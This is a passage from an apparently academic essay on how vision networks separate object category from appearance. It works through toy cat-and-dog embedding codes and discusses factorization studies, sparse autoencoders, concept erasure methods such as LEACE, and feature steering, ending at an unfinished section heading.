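Here *m* is the average of the whole table. The category part, *C*(cat), is the average of the two cats minus *m*, and the appearance part, *A*(fur), is the average of the two furry animals minus *m*. The interaction part, *I*(cat, fur), is what remains of the entry after we subtract the other three. It is zero if changing fur to porcelain shifts the embedding in the same way for cats and dogs.

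In all three codes from the example, *m* is (0, 0). The fur cat's other parts are:

| | Category part | Appearance part | Interaction part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular code | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Slanted code | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) |
| Interacting code | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The perpendicular and slanted codes are both fully additive and differ only in the angle between the category part and the texture part. In the interacting code, the average cat and the average dog have the same representation, so category has no part of its own. Texture accounts for half of that code's variance, and the interaction between category and texture accounts for the other half.

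Like a probe, this method can't separate category from aspects of appearance that always accompany it in the table, so the category part may include Burge's generic cat-shape. The method also needs several photographs per entry, because an unusual background in a single photograph would look like an interaction between category and texture.

### Untangling and abstraction

*Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) gives the best-known geometric account of object recognition. Primates recognise objects in a fraction of a second, although the same object can look very different from one moment to the next. DiCarlo and Cox attribute the difficulty of recognition to the format of the neurons' responses, which they call tangled.

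As a cat turns, moves or comes closer, the responses of a viewer's retinal cells trace out a curved surface in a space with one dimension per cell. Researchers call this surface the cat's object manifold. *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling* explains that the manifold has few dimensions because only a few things vary, such as the cat's pose, position and size. In the early stages of vision, the manifolds of different objects are like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, and no flat boundary divides them. Later stages gradually flatten them and pull them apart, until a weighted sum of the responses can separate cats from dogs. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* applies the same idea to artificial networks.

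Untangling in this sense doesn't require perpendicular directions. The slanted code is untangled because a straight line separates its cats from its dogs. Untangling can also be measured without using categories. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes a measure that sorts objects into two groups at random and finds the largest number of objects for which a flat boundary can usually separate the groups. A network could score well on this measure by keeping every object distinct, even if it placed no cat near any other cat.

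Buckner gives a similar philosophical account in *Empiricism without Magic*. He argues that convolutional networks perform "transformational abstraction", in which successive layers convert representations of particular examples into formats that tolerate more irrelevant variation. He thinks this helps with an old dispute about general ideas. Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". Berkeley ridiculed this, and he and Hume held that people reason with particular triangles that stand for all the rest. Their view leaves open how the mind picks suitable examples, which Hume attributed to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". Buckner argues that the mind can move from examples to abstractions and back, and he uses networks to explain how.

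An additive code makes it easy to describe both how to get from particular cats to the category and how to get back. In the perpendicular code, averaging the two cats gives (1, 0), which is neither furry nor porcelain and involves no contradiction. Adding (0, 1) turns it back into a fur cat. In the interacting code, averaging out the texture also removes the category. Tolerance alone isn't enough to recover a particular cat, because a fully invariant code has no texture part to add. Buckner's solution therefore suits codes that keep appearance as a separate part better than codes that discard it.

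### Which strategy makes a network more like the brain?

Lindsey and Issa measured both strategies in a large collection of networks. They took 100 scenes, each with an object on a natural background, and varied one property at a time, making ten versions of each scene per property. The properties were the object's pose (including its position and size), the background, the lighting and the camera's viewpoint.

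Invariance to pose is high if changing the pose causes little of the total variance, and factorization is high if the variance from pose lies along different directions from the variance caused by everything else.

To find the directions along which responses vary when anything other than pose changes, Lindsey and Issa averaged the responses to each scene over its ten poses. They kept enough of the main directions of variation in these averages to cover 90% of the variance. Because the 90% threshold is arbitrary, they also used a measure that doesn't need one. It compares two covariance matrices, which record how the units vary together. *P* is the matrix for changes in pose, and *Q* is the matrix for changes in everything else.

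factorization = 1 − tr(*P*ᵀ*Q*) / √(tr(*P*ᵀ*P*) · tr(*Q*ᵀ*Q*))

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Both measures give 0.64 for texture in the slanted code, and they gave similar results for real networks.

Training increased the factorization of all four properties in the final layers, compared with an untrained ResNet-50. It usually increased invariance to background and lighting but usually decreased invariance to pose and viewpoint. In macaques, object identity was more factorized from other information, and more invariant to it, in the inferior temporal cortex than in V4.

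The researchers then tested how well each network predicted 12 datasets of neural recordings, brain scans and behaviour from monkeys and humans. Networks with higher factorization consistently made better predictions. Invariance to background and lighting also correlated with better predictions, but invariance to pose and viewpoint had no correlation or a negative one. Factorization helped identify the most brain-like networks even after the researchers accounted for classification accuracy. The results for pose and viewpoint also held when they measured factorization on natural videos.

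This is good evidence that the more brain-like networks keep pose information along separate directions instead of discarding it. It is weaker evidence about category, because "everything else" included the background, lighting and viewpoint as well as the object. A network could score high for pose mainly because pose and background use different directions. Lindsey and Issa acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational, and suggest training networks to factorize more strongly to see whether this makes them more like the brain.

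### What perpendicular directions add

Uselis and colleagues ask what geometry embeddings must have for classifiers trained on some combinations of properties to work on all combinations. They keep the network that computes the embeddings fixed and train one linear classifier per property on the embeddings of a permitted set of combinations.

They set three requirements. Divisibility means that, for every combination of properties, the classifiers would assign that combination to some point in the embedding space. Transferability means that classifiers trained on any permitted set identify every combination correctly, which implies divisibility. Stability means that classifiers trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every image.

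The theorem covers *k* properties with two values each, and classifiers that learn by gradient descent on the logistic loss, a standard measure of error. The permitted sets can be either all those with 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total, or all those that consist of one combination and the *k* others that differ from it in a single property. With ten properties, each set contains 513 of the 1,024 combinations under the first rule, and only 11 under the second. Under either rule, a model that meets all three requirements must have embeddings with no interaction part, and the shifts for different properties must be perpendicular. Conversely, any embedding with this geometry meets the requirements.

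In the cat-and-dog example, we can train on any three of the four animals under both rules. This kind of training approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The earlier probes had to give every training animal a score of exactly 1 or −1. Here, if we scale the weights so that the animals at the edges of the gap score 1 and −1, animals further from the boundary can have scores further from zero. The table shows the category score of the animal left out of training, where a positive score means cat.

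| Animal left out | Perpendicular code | Slanted code | Interacting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur cat | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Porcelain cat | 1 | −0.2 | −3 |
| Fur dog | −1 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Porcelain dog | −1 | −1 | 3 |

The slanted code is fully additive, and some classifiers can classify all four animals correctly. But ordinary training finds such a classifier from only two of the four training sets. When the porcelain cat is missing, the position of the gap depends only on the fur cat and the fur dog, so the classifier doesn't learn to cancel the effect of texture on the first number. In the perpendicular code, texture doesn't affect that number. So if the category and texture directions differ, additivity ensures that a suitable classifier exists. If the directions are also perpendicular, ordinary training will find one from any three animals.

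The same animals illustrate the proof. If the training set lacks the porcelain cat, the fur cat is the only cat, so it must lie at the edge of the gap and score exactly 1. If the training set lacks the fur cat instead, the porcelain cat must score 1 for the same reason. By stability, both training sets produce the same classifier, so both cats score 1. Likewise, both dogs score −1. Changing an animal's texture therefore never changes its category score, and a similar argument shows that changing its category never changes its texture score, which is 1 for fur and −1 for porcelain.

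The classifier's weights point along the shortest line between the two classes. When the porcelain cat is missing, this line runs from the fur cat to a point on the segment joining the two dogs. When the porcelain dog is missing, it runs from a point on the segment joining the two cats to the fur dog. Stability gives both lines the same length and direction, so these two points must have the same sum as the fur cat and the fur dog. Their texture scores must therefore add up to 2. No mixture of fur and porcelain can score above 1, so both points must be purely furry, and both lines join the fur cat to the fur dog.

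The shift from a fur dog to a fur cat is therefore parallel to the weights, which also determine its length. The same argument gives the same shift for the porcelain animals, so the code is additive. Changing the texture never changes the category score, so the texture shift must be perpendicular to the weights, and therefore to the category shift.

The proof depends heavily on stability, which Uselis and colleagues regard as an idealisation. They show with several examples that, without stability, linear classifiers can identify every combination perfectly even though the code is far from additive. The theorem also concerns classifiers retrained on many different datasets, while developers usually train a network once on one dataset. So a model that recognises a porcelain cat it has never seen need not represent category and appearance along perpendicular directions.

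### How close real embeddings come

Uselis and colleagues tested embeddings on simple drawn shapes, photographs of real objects and computer-rendered animals. The animal set is the most relevant here because it combines 68 animal characters with 64 backgrounds, three sizes and three textures.

They estimated a part for each value of each property by averaging, as above, and then measured how well sums of these parts reproduced the embeddings:

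*R*² = 1 − (squared distances from embeddings to sums of parts) / (squared distances from embeddings to their mean)

The perpendicular and slanted codes score 1 on this measure, and the interacting code scores 0.5. Before scoring real models, the researchers kept only the directions that linear probes for the listed properties used. They also rescaled these directions to equal variance so that a few strong ones couldn't inflate the score.

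Real models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The effect is clear, but a middling score is hard to interpret. In one of the researchers' illustrations, a two-dimensional code with no information about one of its two properties still scores 0.564 after rescaling. The illustration is much simpler than a real embedding, but it shows that we can't tell from the overall score whether category in particular has its own part of the embedding.

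After the researchers trained probes on 10% of the combinations, models with higher scores were more accurate on unseen ones in all three sets of images. In other tests, where accuracy was close to its maximum, the less additive models did nearly as well as the others, so exact additivity doesn't seem necessary in practice.

The researchers measured angles with the absolute cosine, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel ones. It averaged 0.09 to 0.12 between directions for different properties, and 0.53 to 0.55 between directions for different values of one property. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, compared with 53 in the slanted code. In an untrained network, the average between different properties was 0.32, so training seems to make the directions more nearly perpendicular.

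Near-perpendicular directions are limited evidence of separation, however, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03, which is lower than the averages for real properties. Those averages also cover all pairs of properties, including horizontal and vertical position, so they don't give the angle between category and texture.

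"Direction" is also a simplification when there are more than two categories. Uselis and colleagues found that continuous properties, such as position, usually needed at most four dimensions and often no more than two. Properties with separate values, such as which of 68 animals an image shows, needed more, so category in that case occupies a subspace rather than a line.

### When the appearance part disappears

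A network could also lose the appearance part altogether, leaving only *m* and the category part, as in the fully invariant code. This happens in the limit called neural collapse, which a classifier can approach if training continues long after it has learned to classify every training image correctly. In the last layer before the class scores, the embeddings of all the cats converge towards one point and those of all the dogs towards another. The points for different classes also become equally spaced.

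Whether collapse removes texture information depends on the training labels. If training used four labels, such as "fur cat" and "porcelain dog", full collapse would put the representations of the four animals at the corners of a tetrahedron, all equally far apart. Category, texture and the interaction between them would each account for a third of the variance. The representation would still encode texture, but it would not be the sum of a category part and a texture part, and a category classifier trained on any three of the animals would misclassify the fourth.

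Training on captions or by self-supervision pushes embeddings less strongly toward collapse by category. Even in a network trained on category labels, earlier layers can keep information about appearance, and collapse on the training images doesn't guarantee collapse on new ones. In Lindsey and Issa's study, training usually reduced invariance to pose and viewpoint on the test scenes, whereas collapse would have raised it close to 1. Those scenes were synthetic, though, so some of the networks may have come close to collapse on their training images.

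### Is a direction a constituent?

If researchers found a perfectly additive, perpendicular code in a real network, it would not be evidence against Burge's computation claim, since the network would still have computed the category from the pixels. It would support accompaniment, because every embedding would have both a category part and an appearance part. It could count against only the claim that category and appearance share a vehicle, and that would depend on whether a direction is a constituent, a part of the representation in the way that the word "cat" is part of "furry cat".

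There is a reasonable case that an additive code has constituents. The same category part occurs in the embedding of every cat, just as the word "cat" occurs in both "furry cat" and "porcelain cat". This part can combine with new textures, and a later layer can respond to it while ignoring texture. That may be enough if constituents are identified by what they do.

Someone who thinks that constituents must be distinct pieces will object that an embedding is a single point, which we can split up however we like. A wind blowing towards the north-east has a northward and an eastward component, but it is still one wind. Uselis and colleagues prove a result that strengthens this objection. If we add any vector to all the category parts and subtract it from all the appearance parts, every embedding stays the same, so the embeddings fix only the differences between parts, such as cat minus dog.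 Subtracting the average picks out one version of the cat part, but this version depends on which animals are in the table. Adding horses would change it even if the network and the cat photographs stayed the same, whereas the word "cat" stays the same when someone writes "horse" on another page.

The objection seems right about the category part of a single embedding, but not about the shift from dog to cat, which stays the same when horses are added to the table. If later layers respond to this shift but not to the shift from porcelain to fur, the network has something that varies with category alone. Whether to call it a representational vehicle is partly a matter of definition.

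Burge could accept a code in which category and appearance lie along perpendicular directions, because he thinks different aspects of a picture represent different properties, and perpendicular directions resemble those aspects. Such a code would refute only the strong version of the shared-vehicle claim, which he rejects.

Evidence against the view that a single representation carries both category and appearance would be more convincing if the network could use one part without the other. For example, it might pass the category part to a later stage without the appearance part, or still classify correctly after researchers removed the appearance part. A large interaction part would instead support the holistic view, provided that it remained after averaging over many photographs and the network relied on it to recognise the cat.

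## How can category be isolated when it is spread over many units?

Researchers have two main methods for isolating a category that no single unit represents. They can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express each embedding as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, or they can edit one part of the embedding and see what changes. Researchers have used both to find parts of CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings that behave much like categories, such as a feature that responds to crashes in both photographs and cartoons. But many features could be mixtures of category and appearance, and the usual purity scores don't distinguish a category from a shared appearance.

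### Why single units mislead

Rotating the perpendicular code by 45 degrees, as before, makes each unit respond to a mixture of category and texture, but a linear probe can still read everything it could before the rotation. Someone who labelled each unit by the image that activates it most would call the first "porcelain cat" and the second "fur cat", and might wrongly conclude that the network has no code for cats in general.

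The choice of axes does matter when a layer applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately. Suppose the function sets negative values to zero. In the original code, the four animals become (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which are all different. In the rotated code, neither dog has a positive value on either unit, so both become (0, 0) and their texture is lost. Training can therefore favour some axes over others, but the favoured axes need not match properties people have words for.

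Units in real networks often respond to a mixture of things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) describes CLIP units that fire for objects as different as mobile phones and rulers. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang et al., 2025) reports that the directions for recurring visual patterns in DINOv2 are spread over many units. This may be why Dorszewski and colleagues found well-fitting one-word labels for fewer than half of the units in each layer.

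### More features than units

A network can also represent more features than it has units, if it gives them directions that are not all perpendicular. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) credits this idea, called superposition, to Elhage and colleagues (2022). For example, two units can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for fur and (−0.5, −0.87) for grass. The embedding is the sum of the directions for whatever the image contains. We read a feature by using its direction as the weights.

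| In the image | Embedding | Cat reading | Fur reading | Grass reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cat, fur | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Cat, fur, grass | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The drawback is that the features interfere with each other. When an image contains one feature, a cut-off at zero removes the errors. When it contains two, each is measured at half strength. When it contains all three, their directions cancel, and the embedding is the same as for an image that contains none of them.

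Interference is much weaker in larger spaces. With random directions in 768 dimensions and seven other features present at full strength, the typical error in a reading is √(7/768), or about 0.1. With 200 other features, it is about 0.5. So superposition works well when there are many possible features but few in any one image. Categories plausibly meet this condition, since most photographs contain no cats, but appearance is less likely to, since every object has some colour, size and position. Fel and colleagues found that DINOv2's representations are only partly sparse, and that position takes up roughly two dimensions in the later layers.

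### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from the embeddings alone, without labels. It computes a list of feature activations *z* from the embedding *h*, and then rebuilds the embedding from them:

*z* = ReLU(*E*(*h* − *b*))

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *b*

Here *E*, *D* and *b* are learned, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction, and the set of directions is called the dictionary. Training minimises

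loss = |*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt embedding. The second penalises activation, which pushes most features to zero for any image, and *λ* balances the two. Some versions replace the second term with a fixed limit, such as 20 active features per image. Rotating the embeddings doesn't affect the result, because the dictionary can rotate with them.

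Minimising this loss doesn't always produce separate features for category and appearance. With the perpendicular code, a dictionary of four directions of length 1 can reconstruct every embedding exactly in at least two ways. One solution has features for cat, dog, fur and porcelain, and the fur cat activates two of them at strength 1, for a total of 2. Another has one feature for each of the four animals, so the fur cat activates only its own feature, with direction (0.71, 0.71), at strength 1.41. The second solution has the lower penalty, although its features mix category with texture.

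Features are less able to mix category with background when the dictionary is too small to give every combination its own feature. Uselis and colleagues used images that combine 68 animals with 64 backgrounds. It would take 132 features to represent each animal and each background separately, but 4,352 to represent every combination. A larger dictionary could therefore produce more features that mix the two.

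### What the features respond to

In CLIP, some features respond to the same thing across very different pictures. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on patch embeddings. One feature fired for photographs of car accidents, for crashed planes and for cartoons of crashes. Another fired for Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and a Brazilian pavement pattern, but not for Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag.

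The researchers found no equivalent features in DINOv2. The nearest match to CLIP's "Brazil" feature responded most strongly to lamps, and DINOv2 split the accident scenes across several visual patterns, such as crumpled metal. The researchers suggest that captions taught CLIP to group images that look different. That seems plausible, but the models were also trained on different images, and the researchers compared the features by hand. CLIP's accident feature also responded to damaged metal in general, so it may partly respond to appearance.

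Features that matter for recognising an object don't have to respond where the object is. Fel and colleagues built a dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2, with about eight active per patch, and found that classification relies on "Elsewhere" features, which fire across the picture except on the object. If these features help to classify a rabbit, then the vector for a patch of grass beside it, unlike the patch's pixels, must carry some information about the animal's category.

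Features also don't match the categories people use. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) found that, in photographs of birds, some features grouped similar images within one species, while others grouped them across several. A feature that spans several species could represent a broader category, or a colour or shape that those species share.

### What purity scores measure

Pach and colleagues score a feature's purity by the similarity of the images that activate it. They compare every pair of images using embeddings from DINOv2 and give more weight to pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. The original units in CLIP's last layer averaged about 0.01. An autoencoder with no more features than the layer had units raised the average to 0.16, and its best feature scored 0.82. When people compared sets of images for two units or features, they judged the higher-scoring one to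 be more focused on a single thing 79% of the time.

The score is higher when images share an appearance as well as a category. One of the highest-scoring features, at about 0.9, responded to close-up pictures of koalas. A feature that fired for furry, porcelain and cartoon cats would be a purer category feature, but it would probably score lower because those images look less alike. A feature for blue things would probably also score low, even if it responded only to colour.

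Pach and colleagues also compared features with the biological classification of species. They trained an autoencoder that learns features in nested groups, from a few broad ones to many narrow ones. The images that activated a feature in the later groups generally came from more closely related species. This test doesn't use DINOv2 to measure similarity, but closely related species tend to look alike.

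In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found that the average monosemanticity score (Pach and colleagues' term) changed little when they replaced a trained autoencoder with an untrained one or with random activations. Some of the improvement over CLIP's original units may therefore come from sparsity rather than from learning the right features.

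Chiaburu and colleagues tried a different measure. A language model is given captions for parts of images and proposes a description of what a feature responds to. It then uses that description to predict how strongly other parts will activate the feature. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the average correlation between predicted and actual activation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. This measure didn't correlate with the monosemanticity score.

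This measure is unsuitable for comparing category with appearance because the researchers asked the captioning model to describe the texture, shapes and colours and to focus only on visual details. A feature for cats could therefore score well only if words describing cats' appearance were enough to predict it.

Klotz and colleagues compared features directly with human annotations of birds' attributes, such as the pattern on the belly, and of the categories of objects in everyday scenes. For each attribute or category, they chose up to three features whose combined activity best matched the annotations. The matches were better for the object categories than for the birds' attributes. The researchers attribute this to the object categories being fewer and more distinct, so the result doesn't show that autoencoders isolate category better than appearance. For both, the features did worse than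 linear probes on the full embedding, so the embeddings contained information that the chosen features did not capture.

None of these measures shows whether a feature represents category, appearance or a mixture of the two. To identify a feature that represents the category "cat", researchers would need images like those of Zeman and colleagues, which vary category and shape separately. The feature should respond to cats of every texture and pose but not to furry dogs in the same poses.

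### Larger dictionaries and repeated runs

A larger dictionary improves the best features more than the typical one. For the nested autoencoder on CLIP's last layer, Pach and colleagues found that the average score rose from 0.16 to 0.23 when the dictionary had four times as many features as the layer had units, then fell to 0.13 at 64 times. The best feature scored 1.00 at the largest size. But a feature that fires only for two nearly identical photographs would also score close to 1.

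Klotz and colleagues also tested whether the matched features switch on when their attribute appears and off when it disappears. They used an image generator to alter one attribute of a bird, such as making a plain breast spotted, or to remove one kind of object from a scene. For one type of autoencoder on the bird images, the match with the annotations kept improving up to 2,048 features, but the response to the edits peaked with far fewer features and then fell sharply. In the everyday scenes, the response also eventually declined for three of the four autoencoder types. The researchers recommend moderate dictionary sizes. More mixtures in the larger dictionaries could explain the decline, but the experiment doesn't test this.

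The features can also differ between runs on the same vision model. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports that small changes in the training data can change the dictionary considerably. To make the features more consistent, it requires each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real embeddings. Fel and colleagues adopted this method for the same reason. A "cat" feature that appears in only one run is weak evidence that the network itself uses that feature.

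Sparse autoencoders can also explain most of the variance in their data while missing most of its true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial 100-dimensional data made from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. If the same happens with photographs, an autoencoder could find "green" or "grass" but miss "axolotl".

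### Erasing texture from the slanted code

Erasing a property tests whether an embedding can lose its information about appearance and keep its information about category. In the slanted code, changing the texture shifts the embedding along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The simplest way to erase texture is to remove everything that lies along this direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*, with *u* = (0.6, 0.8)

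For the fur cat, *h* · *u* is 1.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.6. Subtracting 1.6 times *u* from *h* leaves (0.64, −0.48). The same steps take the porcelain cat to the same point and both dogs to (−0.64, 0.48). This removes texture, but it also shortens the category part from length 1 to 0.8, because some of it lay along the texture direction.

How much the edit matters depends on what uses the embedding. Texture already had no effect on the probe with weights 0.8 and −0.6, so its output for both cats is 0.8 before and after the edit. A later layer that used only the first number would get 1.6 and 0.4 for the two cats before the edit and 0.64 for both afterward.

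Other methods choose the direction differently. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a probe for texture, removes the direction of the probe's weights, and repeats until no probe can read texture. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead removes the correlation between the embedding and the property while changing the embeddings as little as possible on average. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) classes INLP as a predictive method and LEACE as one based on covariance. The formula for LEACE is

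*h*′ = *h* − *W*⁻¹*PW*(*h* − *μ*)

where *μ* is the average embedding. *W* rescales the space so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the part that correlates with the property, and *W*⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. The results for the slanted code, with equal numbers of all four animals, are:

| Edit | Fur cat | Porcelain cat | Length of category part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.6, 0.8) | (0.4, −0.8) | 1 |
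| Remove the texture direction | (0.64, −0.48) | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.8 |
| INLP, one round | (1.6, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 1 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| LEACE | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

After one round of INLP, the first number still contains some texture information, so a second round removes that number and the category with it. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a second round removes much less of the category information. LEACE keeps the whole category part because it subtracts only the shift that texture causes. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common way of steering a model away from a property is a special case of LEACE, and also describes edits that reverse a property. For example, doubling the LEACE edit turns the fur cat into the porcelain one.

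LEACE does affect category when category and texture are correlated. Suppose that, in the perpendicular code, three quarters of the cats are furry and three quarters of the dogs are porcelain. Erasing texture then moves the furry cats to (0.5, 0), the porcelain cats to (1.5, 0), the furry dogs to (−1.5, 0) and the porcelain dogs to (−0.5, 0). The gap between the average cat and the average dog along the category direction shrinks from 2 to 1.5.

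Some texture information also remains. Furry and porcelain animals now have the same average, so a linear probe trained on all of them learns nothing about texture, but one trained only on cats can still recover it perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasing a property overall from erasing it within each class, and warns that nonlinear predictors may still recover a property that LEACE has erased.

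Side effects also occur in practice. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) studies how to stop image generators from producing particular objects or artistic styles. For both objects and styles, erasing one concept noticeably degraded others. According to the paper, this is especially likely when the concepts are correlated or their directions are not perpendicular, as in the slanted code.

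### Swapping one part between two images

Researchers can also replace a property with its value from another image instead of erasing it. Distributed alignment search is a method for finding which part of the embedding to swap. It learns a rotation of the embedding space while the network's weights stay fixed. For each pair of images, it copies a few of the rotated coordinates from one embedding to the other and lets the network finish its computation. Training adjusts the rotation until these swaps change the network's answers as intended. If the coordinates carry category, copying them from a porcelain dog to a fur cat should change the network's answer for category to "dog" and leave its answer for material as "fur".

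In the perpendicular code, copying the first number gives (−1, 1), which is exactly where the fur dog is. In the slanted code, it gives (−1.6, 0.8), but the real fur dog is at (−0.4, 0.8). Suitable probes still classify the copied point as "dog" and "fur", so the swap passes a test that checks only whether those answers are right. The point is in the wrong place because the swap also copied the part of the porcelain texture that lies along the category direction.

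### Turning one feature up or down

Steering changes the activation of one sparse-autoencoder feature and rebuilds the embedding. Stevens and colleagues add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen feature changes. When they suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in CLIP's representation of a blue jay, a bird classifier labelled it a Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. This supports the claim that the classifier identifies species partly by colour. It doesn't show that the category "bird" remains when colour is removed, because the task was to distinguish bird species.

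The researchers also suppressed a "sand" feature in DINOv2, then labeled each part of the image with a classifier. Areas of sand became "earth, ground" or "water", and the rest of the picture kept its labels. They conclude that the features are independent in practice, but they give only an example and don't measure side effects. If the feature was already inactive in a patch of sky, setting it to zero there would change nothing. A better test would be whether the sandy patches keep their brightness and position.

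Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They gave it a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they increased a "pencil" feature, the poem began to mention attributes of pencils and finally only pencils. When they reduced a "knife" feature in a photograph of a cutting board, the model first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still describing the board and the strawberries.

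The researchers measured the intended effect by asking for a one-word description of each image and comparing that word with the images that most activate the steered feature. Steering raised the average similarity from 0.211 to 0.263 on ordinary photographs. For comparison, random pairs of images and class names scored 0.185, and correct pairs scored 0.283. The effect is strong, but the measure doesn't show what else changed. The poem suggests that strong steering can crowd out everything else.

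Steering can also help identify a feature. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) argues that the images that most activate a feature may not reveal what it represents when the feature doesn't correspond to one place in the image. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) activates a feature while the vision model processes a blank white image, then has a language model describe what the image appears to show. The blank image has no background or objects that could mislead the description.

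### Edits that no image would produce

A network's response to an edited embedding might not reveal how it processes real images, because there may be no image that produces that embedding. The point (−1.6, 0.8) in the slanted code belongs to none of the four animals. Likewise, Pach and colleagues set the pencil feature to the same value in every patch, although few photographs show pencils everywhere. Requiring each feature's direction to be an average of real embeddings reduces this risk, but adding a large multiple of that direction can still produce an unrealistic embedding.

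Klotz and colleagues avoid the problem by editing the image, so the new embedding comes from an actual picture, though a synthetic one. They also checked for side effects and report that features matched to the unaltered attributes remained stable. But this shows only that a feature responds to an attribute, not that the network uses the feature to reach its answer.

Another objection is that a flexible search can find a direction that controls the answer even though the network never uses it. Suppose that two numbers in an embedding are (1, 0) for cats and (−1, 0) for dogs. Later layers ignore the first number and get the category from elsewhere. The second number is 0 for every real image, but a positive value would push the answer strongly towards "cat". Replacing a dog's component along the direction (0.71, 0.71) with a cat's adds (1, 1) to the dog's embedding, which becomes (0, 1), and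 the network answers "cat". The replacement works only because the direction combines the first number, which differs between cats and dogs, with the second, which affects the answer but never varies in real images.

Korznikov and colleagues show that a flexible method can succeed for the wrong reasons. In language models, autoencoders with some parts fixed at or near random values did about as well as fully trained ones, including on a test of targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72 for the fully trained ones). For vision models, Klotz and colleagues found that untrained autoencoders scored close to zero on their test of responses to image edits. This is reassuring, but an untrained autoencoder is easier to outperform than the partly trained ones that Korznikov and colleagues used.

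One way to catch the false discovery in the example is to split the direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't. The part that affects them is the second number, which is 0 for every real cat and dog, so the network can't be using it to tell cats from dogs.

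## Can a model be trained to keep the two apart?

Training can separate category from some aspects of appearance, such as colour and position, but the images alone don't determine how to separate them. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that whenever independent factors explain a set of images, mixtures of those factors explain the images equally well. Paired images, labels or deliberately altered copies can rule out the mixtures. Separating category from shape is harder, because an object's shape largely determines its category.

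### Two definitions of disentanglement

Factors are the things that vary from image to image, such as the kind of object, its colour and its position. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) adopts the usual definition of a disentangled code, in which each unit responds to changes in one factor and hardly at all to changes in the others. The perpendicular code for cats and dogs meets this definition. Rotating it by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both factors, so it no longer counts as disentangled.

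Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, propose a definition of disentanglement that starts from transformations of the world and doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Their example is a grid with one object that can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour around a circle of hues. If the object leaves the grid at one edge, it comes back at the opposite edge. The changes of each kind form a group, which means that any two of them combine into another change of the same kind and each can be undone.

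The code must mirror these changes. If *f*(*w*) is the code for a state of the world *w*, and *g* is a change, then

*f*(*g* · *w*) = *g* · *f*(*w*)

so changing the object and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then changing the code. The code is disentangled if its space divides into subspaces and each kind of change affects only its own subspace. A subspace can have several dimensions and needn't line up with any unit.

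Colour shows why using several dimensions for one property can help. Hues form a circle, so a code that gives hue a single number has to cut the circle somewhere, and nearly identical hues on either side of the cut get very different numbers. With two numbers, the code can place each hue on a circle, where a change of hue is a rotation.

The definition also rules out some separations that sound reasonable, such as giving rotation about each of the three axes its own subspace. These rotations can't be separated because their order affects the result. Turning a cat 90 degrees about a horizontal axis and then about a vertical one leaves it facing a different way than doing the same turns in reverse order. Orientation as a whole can still be separate from colour.

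Category fits awkwardly into this scheme. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) explains that, in object classification, moving or recolouring an object counts as a symmetry because it leaves the object's identity unchanged. Category is therefore what these transformations preserve. To give it a subspace in the cat-and-dog example, we have to count replacing a cat with a dog as a transformation too.

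### Scoring a code

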